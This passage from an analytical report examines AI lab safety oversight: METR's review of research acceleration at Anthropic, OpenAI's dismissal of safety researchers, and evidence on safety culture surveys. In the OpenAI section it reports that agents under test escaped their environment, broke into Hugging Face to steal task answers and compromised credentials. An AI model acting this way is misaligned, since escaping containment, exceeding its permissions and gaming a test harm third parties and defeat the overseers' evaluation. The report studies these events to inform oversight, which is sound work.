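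The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but someone who read only the public sentence could easily have thought the threshold was still some way off. The public rating was also hard to compare with February's. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the risk from automated research as staying at "low", but with less conviction because the best tests had saturated. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in its summary table but concluded only that it was "low for the time being" in the argument behind the table.

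| Step | What Anthropic had written down | What it left to judgement | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the release of Opus 4.6 | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's work | How much of the job counts as all of it | The wording |
| Automated tests | Tasks, and thresholds for some of them | What to conclude once the model had passed most of them | The scores in the system card |
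| Staff survey | Questions and a fixed choice of answers | Whom to ask, and each person's estimate | The public saw the totals; METR also saw the questions |
| Follow-up | A short explanation of why five people's answers did not count against the result | Which answers to query, and how to count a missing one | METR saw summaries of the conversations |
| February conclusion | Risk "very low" | Whether answers of "under 50%" support "very low" | METR rejected the reasoning but accepted the conclusion |
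| Threshold from July | Progress twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI | Which past period to use, and how much credit AI deserves | The wording |
| August conclusion | "Not yet by a factor of 2" | Whether an uncertain estimate just under two counts as below it | The public saw the sentence; METR also saw the private estimate |

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR then investigated the speed of research directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, the computing power used to train models, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they reviewed employee surveys. They did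 not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear specifications. They said 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

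The public part of the evidence is a capability index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raised the opposite possibility that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores.

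The interviews helped METR understand the reasons for the acceleration. One researcher said that ideas used to take a day or two of work before anyone could test them, so people skipped some experiments, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but called this substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

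METR also looked at informal Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji and said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Individuals could be 12 times faster while the company's progress only doubles, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. One model that economists and AI researchers use treats software progress as proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, labour that is 12 times as effective yields about 3.9 times the progress, and doubling progress requires labour to be about 3.5 times as effective. Cotra also accounted for good ideas becoming harder to find and estimated a gain of roughly ten times, close to what staff reported. The poll results are therefore not absurd, but the estimate depends too much on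 how progress is modelled to confirm them.

The same equation supports an objection to METR's 80% figure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Accounting for that extra compute brings AI's share below half. METR had confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments is a separate input. The dispute matters because the threshold excludes acceleration from other inputs.

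### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

On the same day as this assessment, METR published its verdict on Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had put the acceleration below that threshold. In early November, it said in its filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, went further than METR and judged that Anthropic had already crossed it.

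The numbers behind these verdicts are close, and the verdicts depend heavily on which past period is used for comparison. METR estimated a doubling relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If that was a slow period for Anthropic, as METR thought possible, the acceleration relative to the fastest sustained rate would be smaller, so someone could accept all of METR's published figures and still deny that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

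An early warning should come before anyone is certain. Anthropic said in February that it would have to make its Risk Reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that its model could not automate research. A false alarm would therefore mean some extra analysis, while a missed warning could leave the company unprepared for the danger the threshold was meant to flag. Given this difference, a central estimate just under two, with a plausible chance that the true value is over two, is a good reason to act as if the company had crossed the threshold.

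METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outsiders cannot settle the question. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, which included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In May METR had recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency as an early sign of acceleration. By the autumn Anthropic was sharing estimates of algorithmic progress with METR, but not with the public.

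Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help rival labs speed up. The safety reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up research could bring on the danger that the threshold is meant to address. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove.

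METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another group of experts might have read it differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all, and backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

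## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026, a dispute between written policy and working norms

METR relied on Anthropic's employees to explain why research there had sped up. Such conversations depend on staff knowing what they may tell an outsider, which was in dispute at OpenAI by the autumn of 2026. The company dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni say they lost their jobs over their dealings with outside safety organisations. Wang says the company gave her a different reason, which concerned an executive's email.

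### From the breach to the dismissals

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code, to steal the answers to their tasks. They also compromised credentials on four other platforms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

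OpenAI brought in METR to examine how the models had behaved. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Balesni worked on the company's internal investigation. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.

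The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the Journal's account that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In a statement that day, OpenAI said the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", but did not mention an outside organisation (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

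A week later, on 8 October, the researchers (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. OpenAI replied the next morning.

### The dispute over outside evaluators

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he says that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him verbally, but never in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR.

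The letter defends Korbak by arguing that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies for it "in real time". It says he made every effort to stay within the policies in place at the time and followed the norms that had governed OpenAI's work with outsiders since its early days. METR also had to be able to trust what OpenAI told it, and the researchers thought this required close contact.

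Balesni's defence relies more on what managers knew. He was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. This required talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his own managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reports that he attributed his dismissal to talking too much to outside safety organisations. He also wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, but the letter offers little direct evidence of that motive.

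In a reply included in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), OpenAI says that a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also claimed a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company's denial that the decisions were "about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI praised the three researchers for their willingness to challenge ideas, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

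OpenAI has serious reasons to enforce such policies. Its safety staff handle details of unreleased models that would help competitors or attackers, and the company has little control over those details if each employee decides what outsiders may see. An unauthorised disclosure can do harm even when it is well meant. Even someone who carefully removes sensitive details must judge which ones are sensitive, and Balesni and the company may have judged differently.

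The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The researchers say they acted "within the working norms of the time", which could be true even if they broke a written rule that people around them also ignored. They say they do not believe they went outside the mandates of their jobs, but they do not say outright in the letter that they complied with every policy. OpenAI denies having punished anyone for raising concerns, but this does not address Korbak's complaint that it punished him for how he talked to METR. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

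### Wang and the executive's email

Wang, who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox alongside her own. According to the letter, she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

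If this is right, the records should be easy to find: two requests to IT, a log of which messages she opened, and her note to the executive. An investigator with access could probably check the story in an afternoon. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed or disputed it.

Wang's case is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats people who work with evaluators. She has warned remaining staff that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". She may be right, but the reason she reports for her own dismissal involved neither. Her dismissal would support the warning only if OpenAI had used the email as a pretext, and nobody has published evidence of that.

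### What an outsider would need to see

OpenAI has not published the policies it says the researchers broke, the findings of its investigation, or a description of what they shared and with whom. It may have good reasons, since a full description could reveal the sensitive information, and employers are often wary of discussing former staff. But without these details, nobody outside can judge whether the penalty was fair. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese news article, relays this complaint from Joshua Achiam, who had left his position as OpenAI's chief futurist in July. Achiam thought there should be limits on safety researchers disclosing technical secrets, but he considered the kind of information involved crucial to whether OpenAI's action was justified.

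Rumours have circulated about the reasons for the dismissals. Some colleagues apparently suspected the three of leaking material for an article in The Information on 1 September about security concerns over OpenAI's Astra model. The researchers deny it and say the article damaged their own work on monitoring. Other rumours concern a board-level memo that one or more of them supposedly shared. The researchers say nobody at OpenAI raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond.

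At least three different things could have happened, and each would say something different about how OpenAI works.

| What may have happened | What an investigator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| No rule yet covered what the researchers did | Policies that are silent on the point, or that OpenAI wrote after the disclosures |
| A rule existed, but managers let staff work around it | Managers who knew and did not object, and colleagues who did the same without penalty |
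| A rule existed, staff generally followed it, and the researchers did not | Clear guidance from before the disclosures, and no sign that anyone senior approved them |

The most important step for an investigator would be to compare the dates of each policy version and each message to METR to see which came first. The board members and executives identified in Balesni's account could confirm or deny that they knew about the outside work. METR presumably has its side of the correspondence, so OpenAI does not have the only copy. It would be hardest to establish whether colleagues had behaved in the same way without penalty, because those colleagues now have a strong reason not to admit it.

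### How a penalty changes what staff tell an evaluator

Suppose a company's policy requires a lawyer's approval before staff share anything about an unreleased model. An evaluator investigating an urgent incident asks an engineer twenty questions a day, and approval takes a week. The engineer answers directly, the manager is pleased with the investigation's progress, and within a month everybody works this way. But the written rule hasn't changed, so if relations with the evaluator sour, a new manager arrives, or something leaks, the company can enforce it against anyone who followed the norm.

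This can happen without the company intending it. A manager may tolerate a shortcut without ever considering whether the employee would be protected later. But the employee carries the risk, which is greatest for staff who deal most with outsiders because they have the most opportunities to break the rule. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for sudden dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is".

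Staff who are unsure what they may share will probably share less than the rules allow. They can still hand over an approved document at little risk, but they are more likely to withhold what an evaluator can learn only by talking to them, such as a doubt about a test result or the admission that reviewers sign before reading. When staff fear punishment, evaluators therefore lose evidence about informal practice first, while still receiving the paperwork.

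A dismissal can greatly reduce what an evaluator learns from interviews. Suppose one employee in five knows that a team skips a safety check, and half of those would say so if an evaluator asked. An evaluator who interviews 15 employees chosen at random has about a 79% chance of hearing about it from at least one. If a dismissal frightens employees so that only a tenth of those who know would speak, the chance drops to about 26%. The evaluator would hear fewer complaints after the dismissal and could easily mistake this for an improvement.

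Whether the dismissals had such an effect at OpenAI is uncertain. The researchers say former colleagues have become afraid to speak. They would be in a position to hear this, but they also have an interest in showing that OpenAI's decision did harm. OpenAI says it encourages critical debate about safety. Nobody has published measurements from before and after the dismissals. An evaluator working there could at least ask staff what guidance they had received about the interview, and compare what they said in interviews with messages they had sent each other months earlier.

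Staff could remain as candid under stricter rules. The researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A narrow written permission, such as one allowing an employee to tell a named evaluator anything about a named incident, protects the employee better than a broad unwritten custom that a manager can later disown. It would also protect the company's secrets, because staff would know which subjects it did not cover.

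### What public statements by staff can show

Some staff speak publicly without waiting for an evaluator to ask. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI, and credit Wang with coining "pacing" in this sense. Axios later reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. That autumn, CBS News carried a video about an Anthropic whistleblower who stood by testimony warning about AI.

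All this evidence comes from people who chose to speak or whom reporters managed to reach, so it probably suffers from selection bias. Employees who are alarmed have more reason to sign a letter or call a reporter than those who think the safety process works tolerably well. The 1,100 signatures therefore cannot show what share of staff are worried. Some who did not sign will have disagreed with the letter, but others may never have seen it, or may have agreed with it but feared for their jobs.

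The bias can also run the other way, with public criticism understating the concern inside a company. When David Robinson left OpenAI and published an essay about its culture in The Atlantic in early October, some readers dismissed it because of the money he might have made. One reader quoted by 凤凰网 wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out. Another joked that people speak freely about AI once they have earned enough from it. If that is true, employees who still need the salary may share Robinson's worries but keep quiet.

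Robinson was unusually well placed to compare the rules with the practice, having led the drafting of the current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases. He wrote that the constant sprint to release no longer allowed the necessary caution, and that the problem lay in the culture, deeper than particular rules or new laws. However, because he had led the drafting of the rules, he also had some reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame them.

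How much such a statement proves depends on what it claims. One reliable witness can establish that a team skipped a check on a certain day, but even a hundred volunteers could not establish how often teams skip checks. A signature on *Pacing the Frontier* shows what the signer thinks governments should do, but almost nothing about what happens in a release review. Testimony can be more useful because questioners can ask the witness for names and dates. Anonymous remarks to a reporter may be franker than signatures or testimony, but readers cannot tell how many people made them or what those people had seen.

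OpenAI could cite the July letter in its defence, since hundreds of its employees signed it and the three researchers do not claim that anyone was dismissed for signing it. This shows some tolerance for dissenting opinions. It is much weaker evidence that staff can talk freely to an evaluator, who needs details of unreleased models and internal decisions. A company could let its staff hold any opinion about AI policy and still dismiss them for sharing such details.

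Public statements are still worth collecting because a company has less control over them than over what an evaluator sees on its premises. Former employees, unlike evaluators, don't depend on the company for access. In the GPT-4o case, the Slack channel about sycophancy became public because employees told reporters about it, after OpenAI had published two accounts that omitted it. An evaluator can treat such a statement as a lead, request the messages or meeting notes it mentions, and ask colleagues who never spoke publicly whether they remember the same events.

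## The Snorre A gas blowout and what safety surveys can detect

A staff survey avoids much of the selection bias in open letters and press interviews by asking everyone, or a random sample, the same questions. Hazardous industries have used such surveys for decades but rarely find out whether a favourable result was right. The Norwegian oil platform Snorre A is an exception. Its staff took a safety culture survey in 2003, and in November 2004 the platform narrowly escaped disaster.

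### The blowout

Snorre A is a floating platform in the northern North Sea, tethered to the seabed by steel pipes. Statoil (now Equinor) took it over in January 2003, becoming its third operator in just over three years. On 28 November 2004, the crew was preparing to reuse a damaged well. Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A* recounts that as they pulled tubing out of the well, the tubing sucked gas up behind it like a piston. The gas escaped into the seabed and rose until the sea under the platform seemed to boil.

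Helicopters evacuated most of the 216 people on the platform, and 35 stayed to stop the blowout. They needed power to pump heavy mud into the well, but restarting the generators could have ignited the gas. They restarted them anyway, mixed the mud on board because supply ships could not approach, and had the well under control the next morning.

The regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority, concluded that only chance and favourable circumstances had prevented a major accident. It identified 28 breaches of the regulations. Onshore staff committed 21 of them while planning the work, and the earliest dated from more than a year before the blowout. Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* reports that Statoil's inquiry blamed poor planning, poor understanding of the risk and a failure to follow the company's governing documents.

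Statoil then worked with Studio Apertura, a research unit linked to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, to analyse the underlying causes. Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) reports that reorganisation had left responsibilities unclear while the platform was very busy, and that staff did not understand risky operations well enough. It adds that the organisation had not sufficiently welcomed "professional objections and critical questions", which weakened its safety barriers.

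### What the survey had missed

Stian Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* uses this sequence of events to test whether a survey can predict accidents. Antonsen also published the study as a 2009 article, *Safety culture assessment: A mission impossible?* The study compared the 2003 survey, which staff answered on a five-point scale, with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. The survey had given a favourable picture of the platform's culture, but the investigators described a very different one.

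Antonsen thought the investigators' description was more accurate. Investigations are more thorough, and an organisation that has just had a serious accident has a strong motive to find out why, which it lacks when it assesses its culture in an ordinary year. In Schein's terms, a questionnaire mostly collects the values people state. Staff can sincerely agree that everyone should speak up about safety while working in a place where objections have no effect.

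Another possible explanation is that the culture deteriorated between the survey and the blowout. But Lindberg quotes the platform's chief safety delegate, who said the weaknesses were long-standing and blamed the two previous owners as well as Statoil.

Hindsight is a more serious objection. Investigators know that something went wrong and look for failings that explain it, and they might find similar failings on platforms that never had a blowout. Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, warn that blaming a poor safety culture can also lead investigators to stop looking for causes too early. The hindsight objection applies less to some of the findings on Snorre A, because a breached well barrier is a physical fact. Judging whether managers had welcomed critical questions depends much more on interpretation.

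Antonsen's comparison also starts from a platform that had an accident, which limits what it can show about prediction. Suppose that 90 of 100 platforms get a favourable survey result and have a 1% chance of a serious accident in the next year, while the other 10 get a poor result and have a 5% chance. The survey would be useful, because platforms with poor results have five times the risk. But 64% of the accidents would still happen on platforms with favourable results, because there are more of them. Snorre A therefore shows that a good survey result cannot rule out serious danger, but it does not show that survey results are unrelated to danger.

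### A second comparison, with a better questionnaire

A Dutch study, *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022), repeated Antonsen's comparison with only a few weeks between the survey and the accident. In 2013 an air force helicopter struck a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing, and the study compared the squadron's survey answers with the accident report.

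The questionnaire was designed to make flattering answers harder to give. Each of its 28 items offered five short descriptions of a workplace, from a "pathological" culture to a "generative" one, instead of a statement to agree or disagree with. The descriptions were in random order and neutral language, so respondents could not easily see which was supposed to be best. Their answers were still flattering. On one item about breaking rules, 63% chose the highest level, at which crews can be trusted to recognise when a rule does not fit the situation. The investigators found that the crew had departed from standard radio calls and turned without clearance, and that this contributed to the accident.

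The title's claim that such surveys "inversely predict" safety is too strong for one accident involving one crew. The answers also contained warnings. When asked what happens after a safety report, 39% of respondents chose the lowest description, that nothing changes, and the investigators noted that a similar accident had happened three years earlier. On another item, 32% said that in practice people broke rules for operational advantage. But the researchers mainly scored each item by its most common answer, which gives little weight to a large minority. The survey's apparent failure to detect a problem may therefore come partly from how the researchers summarised the answers.

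### How a culture survey works

A typical survey has several dozen statements, such as "I can admit a mistake to my supervisor without fear." Staff rate their agreement with each one on a five- or seven-point scale. Researchers group statements that people tend to answer alike into themes, such as management commitment or willingness to raise concerns, and average each person's answers within a theme. They then average across a team or site, because they treat culture as a property of the group.

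A group's average is meaningful only if its members broadly agree. On a five-point scale, a common measure of agreement on a single item is r = 1 − s²/2, where s² is the variance of the answers, a measure of how far they spread around their average. The 2 is the variance expected if people chose among the five answers at random with equal probability. A team scores 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the answers are as spread out as random ones.

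Two teams of ten can have the same average and completely different agreement:

| Team | Answers | Average | Variance (s²) | Agreement (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | Five people answer 5 and five answer 2 | 3.5 | 2.50 | −0.25, which researchers usually treat as 0 |
| United | Five people answer 4 and five answer 3 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.86 |

Everyone on the united team is mildly positive. Half of the divided team is delighted and the other half is unhappy, so the average matches nobody's view on that team. If the survey item is about whether managers listen to objections, the unhappy members may be the ones who have tried objecting. An assessor who sees only the average would treat the two teams alike.

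High agreement can mislead too. If all ten people answer 5 because they know it is the company's official position, r is a perfect 1, just as it would be if they all believed it.

Some staff never answer. Suppose 60 of 100 employees respond and 80% of them, or 48 people, are favourable. The true share of favourable staff could be anywhere from 48%, if all 40 who stayed silent were unfavourable, to 88%, if all of them were favourable. Both extremes are unlikely, but a smaller difference between the two groups could still make the survey result misleading. If the silent staff were half as likely to be favourable as those who answered, the true share would be 64%.

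In the Dutch squadron, 31 of 76 people answered. On one item, 87% of them said that every employee had the authority to make and act on their own judgement of safety. The same calculation puts the true share for the squadron between 36% and 95%. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues point out that the mix of pilots and managers among those who answered resembled that of the squadron. This is mildly reassuring, but people in the same job can have different views on safety, so those who answered may still have differed from those who didn't.

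### Evidence that surveys carry information

The best evidence in favour of surveys comes from American nuclear power. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the country. Two of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site; 48% responded, giving 2,876 usable questionnaires. They kept 60 of the original 110 items, grouped into nine themes.

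The researchers then compared each site's average survey score with records of its performance in 2010, the year of the survey, and in 2011. A correlation of −1 would mean that problems decreased exactly linearly from site to site as scores increased, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship.

| Performance record | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
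|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns of the reactor | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints by site staff to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Errors by staff that led to an adverse event | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Staff injuries serious enough to affect work | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

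The overall score correlated significantly with 6 of 11 measures in 2010 and 7 of 11 in 2011, all in the expected direction. If the survey carried no information, chance would produce about one such result in 22. The measures overlap, so these are not 22 separate tests, but chance is still a poor explanation for the pattern.

The relationships are modest, however. Survey scores and shutdowns in 2010 share about 14% of their variation, which is the square of their correlation. With only 63 sites, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to −0.57. The direction of cause is also uncertain for 2010, because staff answered between June and August, after some of that year's shutdowns, which may have lowered their opinion of the site. The 2011 figures are better evidence of prediction, although old equipment at a site could have caused both low opinions and frequent shutdowns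 in both years.

Research in other industries has found a similar pattern. Morrow and colleagues cite three meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of many earlier ones, in which the correlation between survey scores and accidents or injuries ranged from −0.22 to −0.39. The correlations with safe behaviour were stronger, from 0.43 to 0.61, but staff reported their own behaviour. Someone who wants to look good can give flattering answers about both the company and themselves, which raises the correlation without making anyone safer. The National Academies cite the same three meta-analyses as consistent evidence that safety culture influences behaviour and reduces accidents, but correlations can't support that causal claim.

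Studies that follow workplaces over time are less consistent. Morrow and colleagues describe one by Zohar (2000), in which the safety climate of work groups at a manufacturer predicted minor injuries over the next five months. In another, Neal and Griffin (2006) found that climate predicted staff's motivation to work safely but not the next year's accidents. Mearns and colleagues (2003) studied offshore platforms like Snorre A and found correlations that were in the expected direction but not statistically significant. With only 13 installations, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to reach the usual threshold for significance.

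*Safety culture review*, on the website of a behavioural-safety consultancy, is harsher, finding "non-existent to weak relationships" between climate surveys and safety outcomes. It recommends working on management systems and managers' behaviour. The consultancy sells behavioural programmes, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. But the disagreement is partly about words, since a correlation of −0.25 may seem weak to one reader and useful to another.

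Some favourable evidence is much weaker than the nuclear study. EFCOG (2023), a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reports significant correlations between staff surveys and performance at one contractor, which ran the survey only in 2017 and 2020. Almost anything that improved over those three years would appear to correlate with the survey scores, even if it had nothing to do with culture.

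### From minor events to disasters

All these studies validate surveys against fairly common events, because disasters are too rare to use. If a severe accident happened once per 1,000 years of a site's operation, researchers following 63 sites would wait about 16 years to see one. Morrow and colleagues explain that the nuclear industry therefore relies on lesser events as signs that performance may be declining.

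This works only if minor events and disasters have the same causes, and often they don't. Helmets and handrails, for example, prevent injuries but do little to stop a tank from overflowing. The nuclear survey scores correlated with emergency shutdowns but hardly at all with injuries in the same year, so even two ordinary measures of safety can give different results. *Assessing safety culture* (Wright, Canham and Watson, 2017) describes how a low injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery misled the company before the 2005 explosion there.

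Disasters also tend to require several protections to fail together. Suppose a blowout happens only if four barriers fail on the same job, and each fails on 10% of jobs, independently of the others. All four then fail together on one job in 10,000. Now suppose that on 1% of jobs, a rushed plan from the office disables all four at once. All four now fail together on about one job in 100, so a blowout is roughly 100 times more likely. But each barrier's own failure rate rises only from 10% to 10.9%, which would be easy to miss in the incident statistics and would barely show up even in a survey that tracked everyday failures perfectly.

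Snorre A fits this pattern, since three-quarters of the breaches occurred during planning on land. The platform crew could have answered every question about their own work honestly without knowing how badly others had planned the job. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008), in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, trace the accident to a business culture that sought to optimise performance, and credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform. The crew broke rules to regain control of the well, so a questionnaire that gave high marks for always following procedure would have lowered the platform's score for one of its strengths.

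A reassuring survey result can add to the danger. *HSE and culture*, a guide from the Norwegian regulator now called Havtil, warns that an organisation's judgement can weaken when it is convinced it is good at safety. Managers who have just received a high score have less reason to take the next objection seriously.

Questions about particular practices may be more revealing than questions about attitudes. In a later survey by the Norwegian regulator, 231 platform chiefs, operations leaders, technical staff and worker representatives answered questions about offshore risk analysis. Some admitted that operations had gone ahead without measures to reduce the risk, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Survey reveals offshore risk*. The admission is fairly convincing because they had good reason to give their regulator a better impression. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results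 from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, found that questionnaires and interviews gave different pictures of Norway's rail administration, and argues that questionnaires alone are not enough.

### Surveying an AI company

Safety culture surveys may become more common at AI companies, partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions staff surveys as a sign of a healthy risk culture. The teams that matter most to an auditor are often small, which makes it hard to promise anonymity. Suppose a company publishes an average score of 3.75 for a team of 12 and an average of 4.0 for its 11 non-managers. The team's scores total 45 and the non-managers' scores total 44, so anyone can work out that the manager answered 1.

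Survey organizers usually protect respondents by withholding results for small groups. The auditor then sees results for the research division as a whole, but not for the team that tests for biological weapons knowledge. Small groups also give unstable averages. In the nuclear study, by a calculation from its published statistics, differences between sites accounted for only about 6% of the variation in individual scores. The researchers could still compare sites because they had about 46 answers from each, which gave the averages a reliability of about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. If teams at an AI company differed to the same degree, the average of eight answers would have a reliability of only about 0.32.

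Staff at AI companies also know which answers look good. Many have read about safety culture, and some own shares that could lose value if a poor result became public. Neutral wording did not prevent flattering answers in the Dutch squadron, and it is unlikely to work better on people whose job is to design tests. Bad survey results are therefore more credible than good ones. An auditor should take it seriously if a third of reviewers say they have signed off results before reading them, because the reviewers had strong reasons to deny it, but would learn much less if nobody said so.

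Randomised response can make it safer for employees to answer honestly. Each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so nobody can treat a "yes" as a confession. If 60% answer "yes", the coin accounts for 50 percentage points, and the other 10 come from the half who told the truth, so about 20% of staff have done what the question asks about. The coin tosses also make the estimate less precise. With 50 respondents, the true figure could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly half. Anthropic's survey on whether its model could automate research had 16 respondents.

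The hardest problem is finding out whether a survey works. Nuclear sites have shutdown records, inspection findings and complaints to a regulator, all counted the same way across the industry. AI companies have a few well-known incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but no comparable record of lesser ones. An auditor could start one by counting late test results, safeguards that failed after release, and agents that acted outside their permissions. But each company would have to count them the same way, and a company that looked harder for problems would appear less safe.

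Even with good records, researchers would have very few AI companies to compare. A correlation of about 0.25 was enough to pass the usual statistical test with 63 nuclear sites, but with five AI companies it would have to exceed 0.88. Researchers could get more cases by comparing teams within each company, but these small groups have the least stable averages, and their members are the easiest to identify.

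## The Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where resident inspectors missed what a culture assessment later found

Assessors can rely less on a questionnaire if they combine it with interviews, observation and documents. Consultants did this in 2003 at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio. A year earlier the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, had discovered that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had kept inspectors at the plant while this was happening and had considered the plant a good performer.

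### How the corrosion developed

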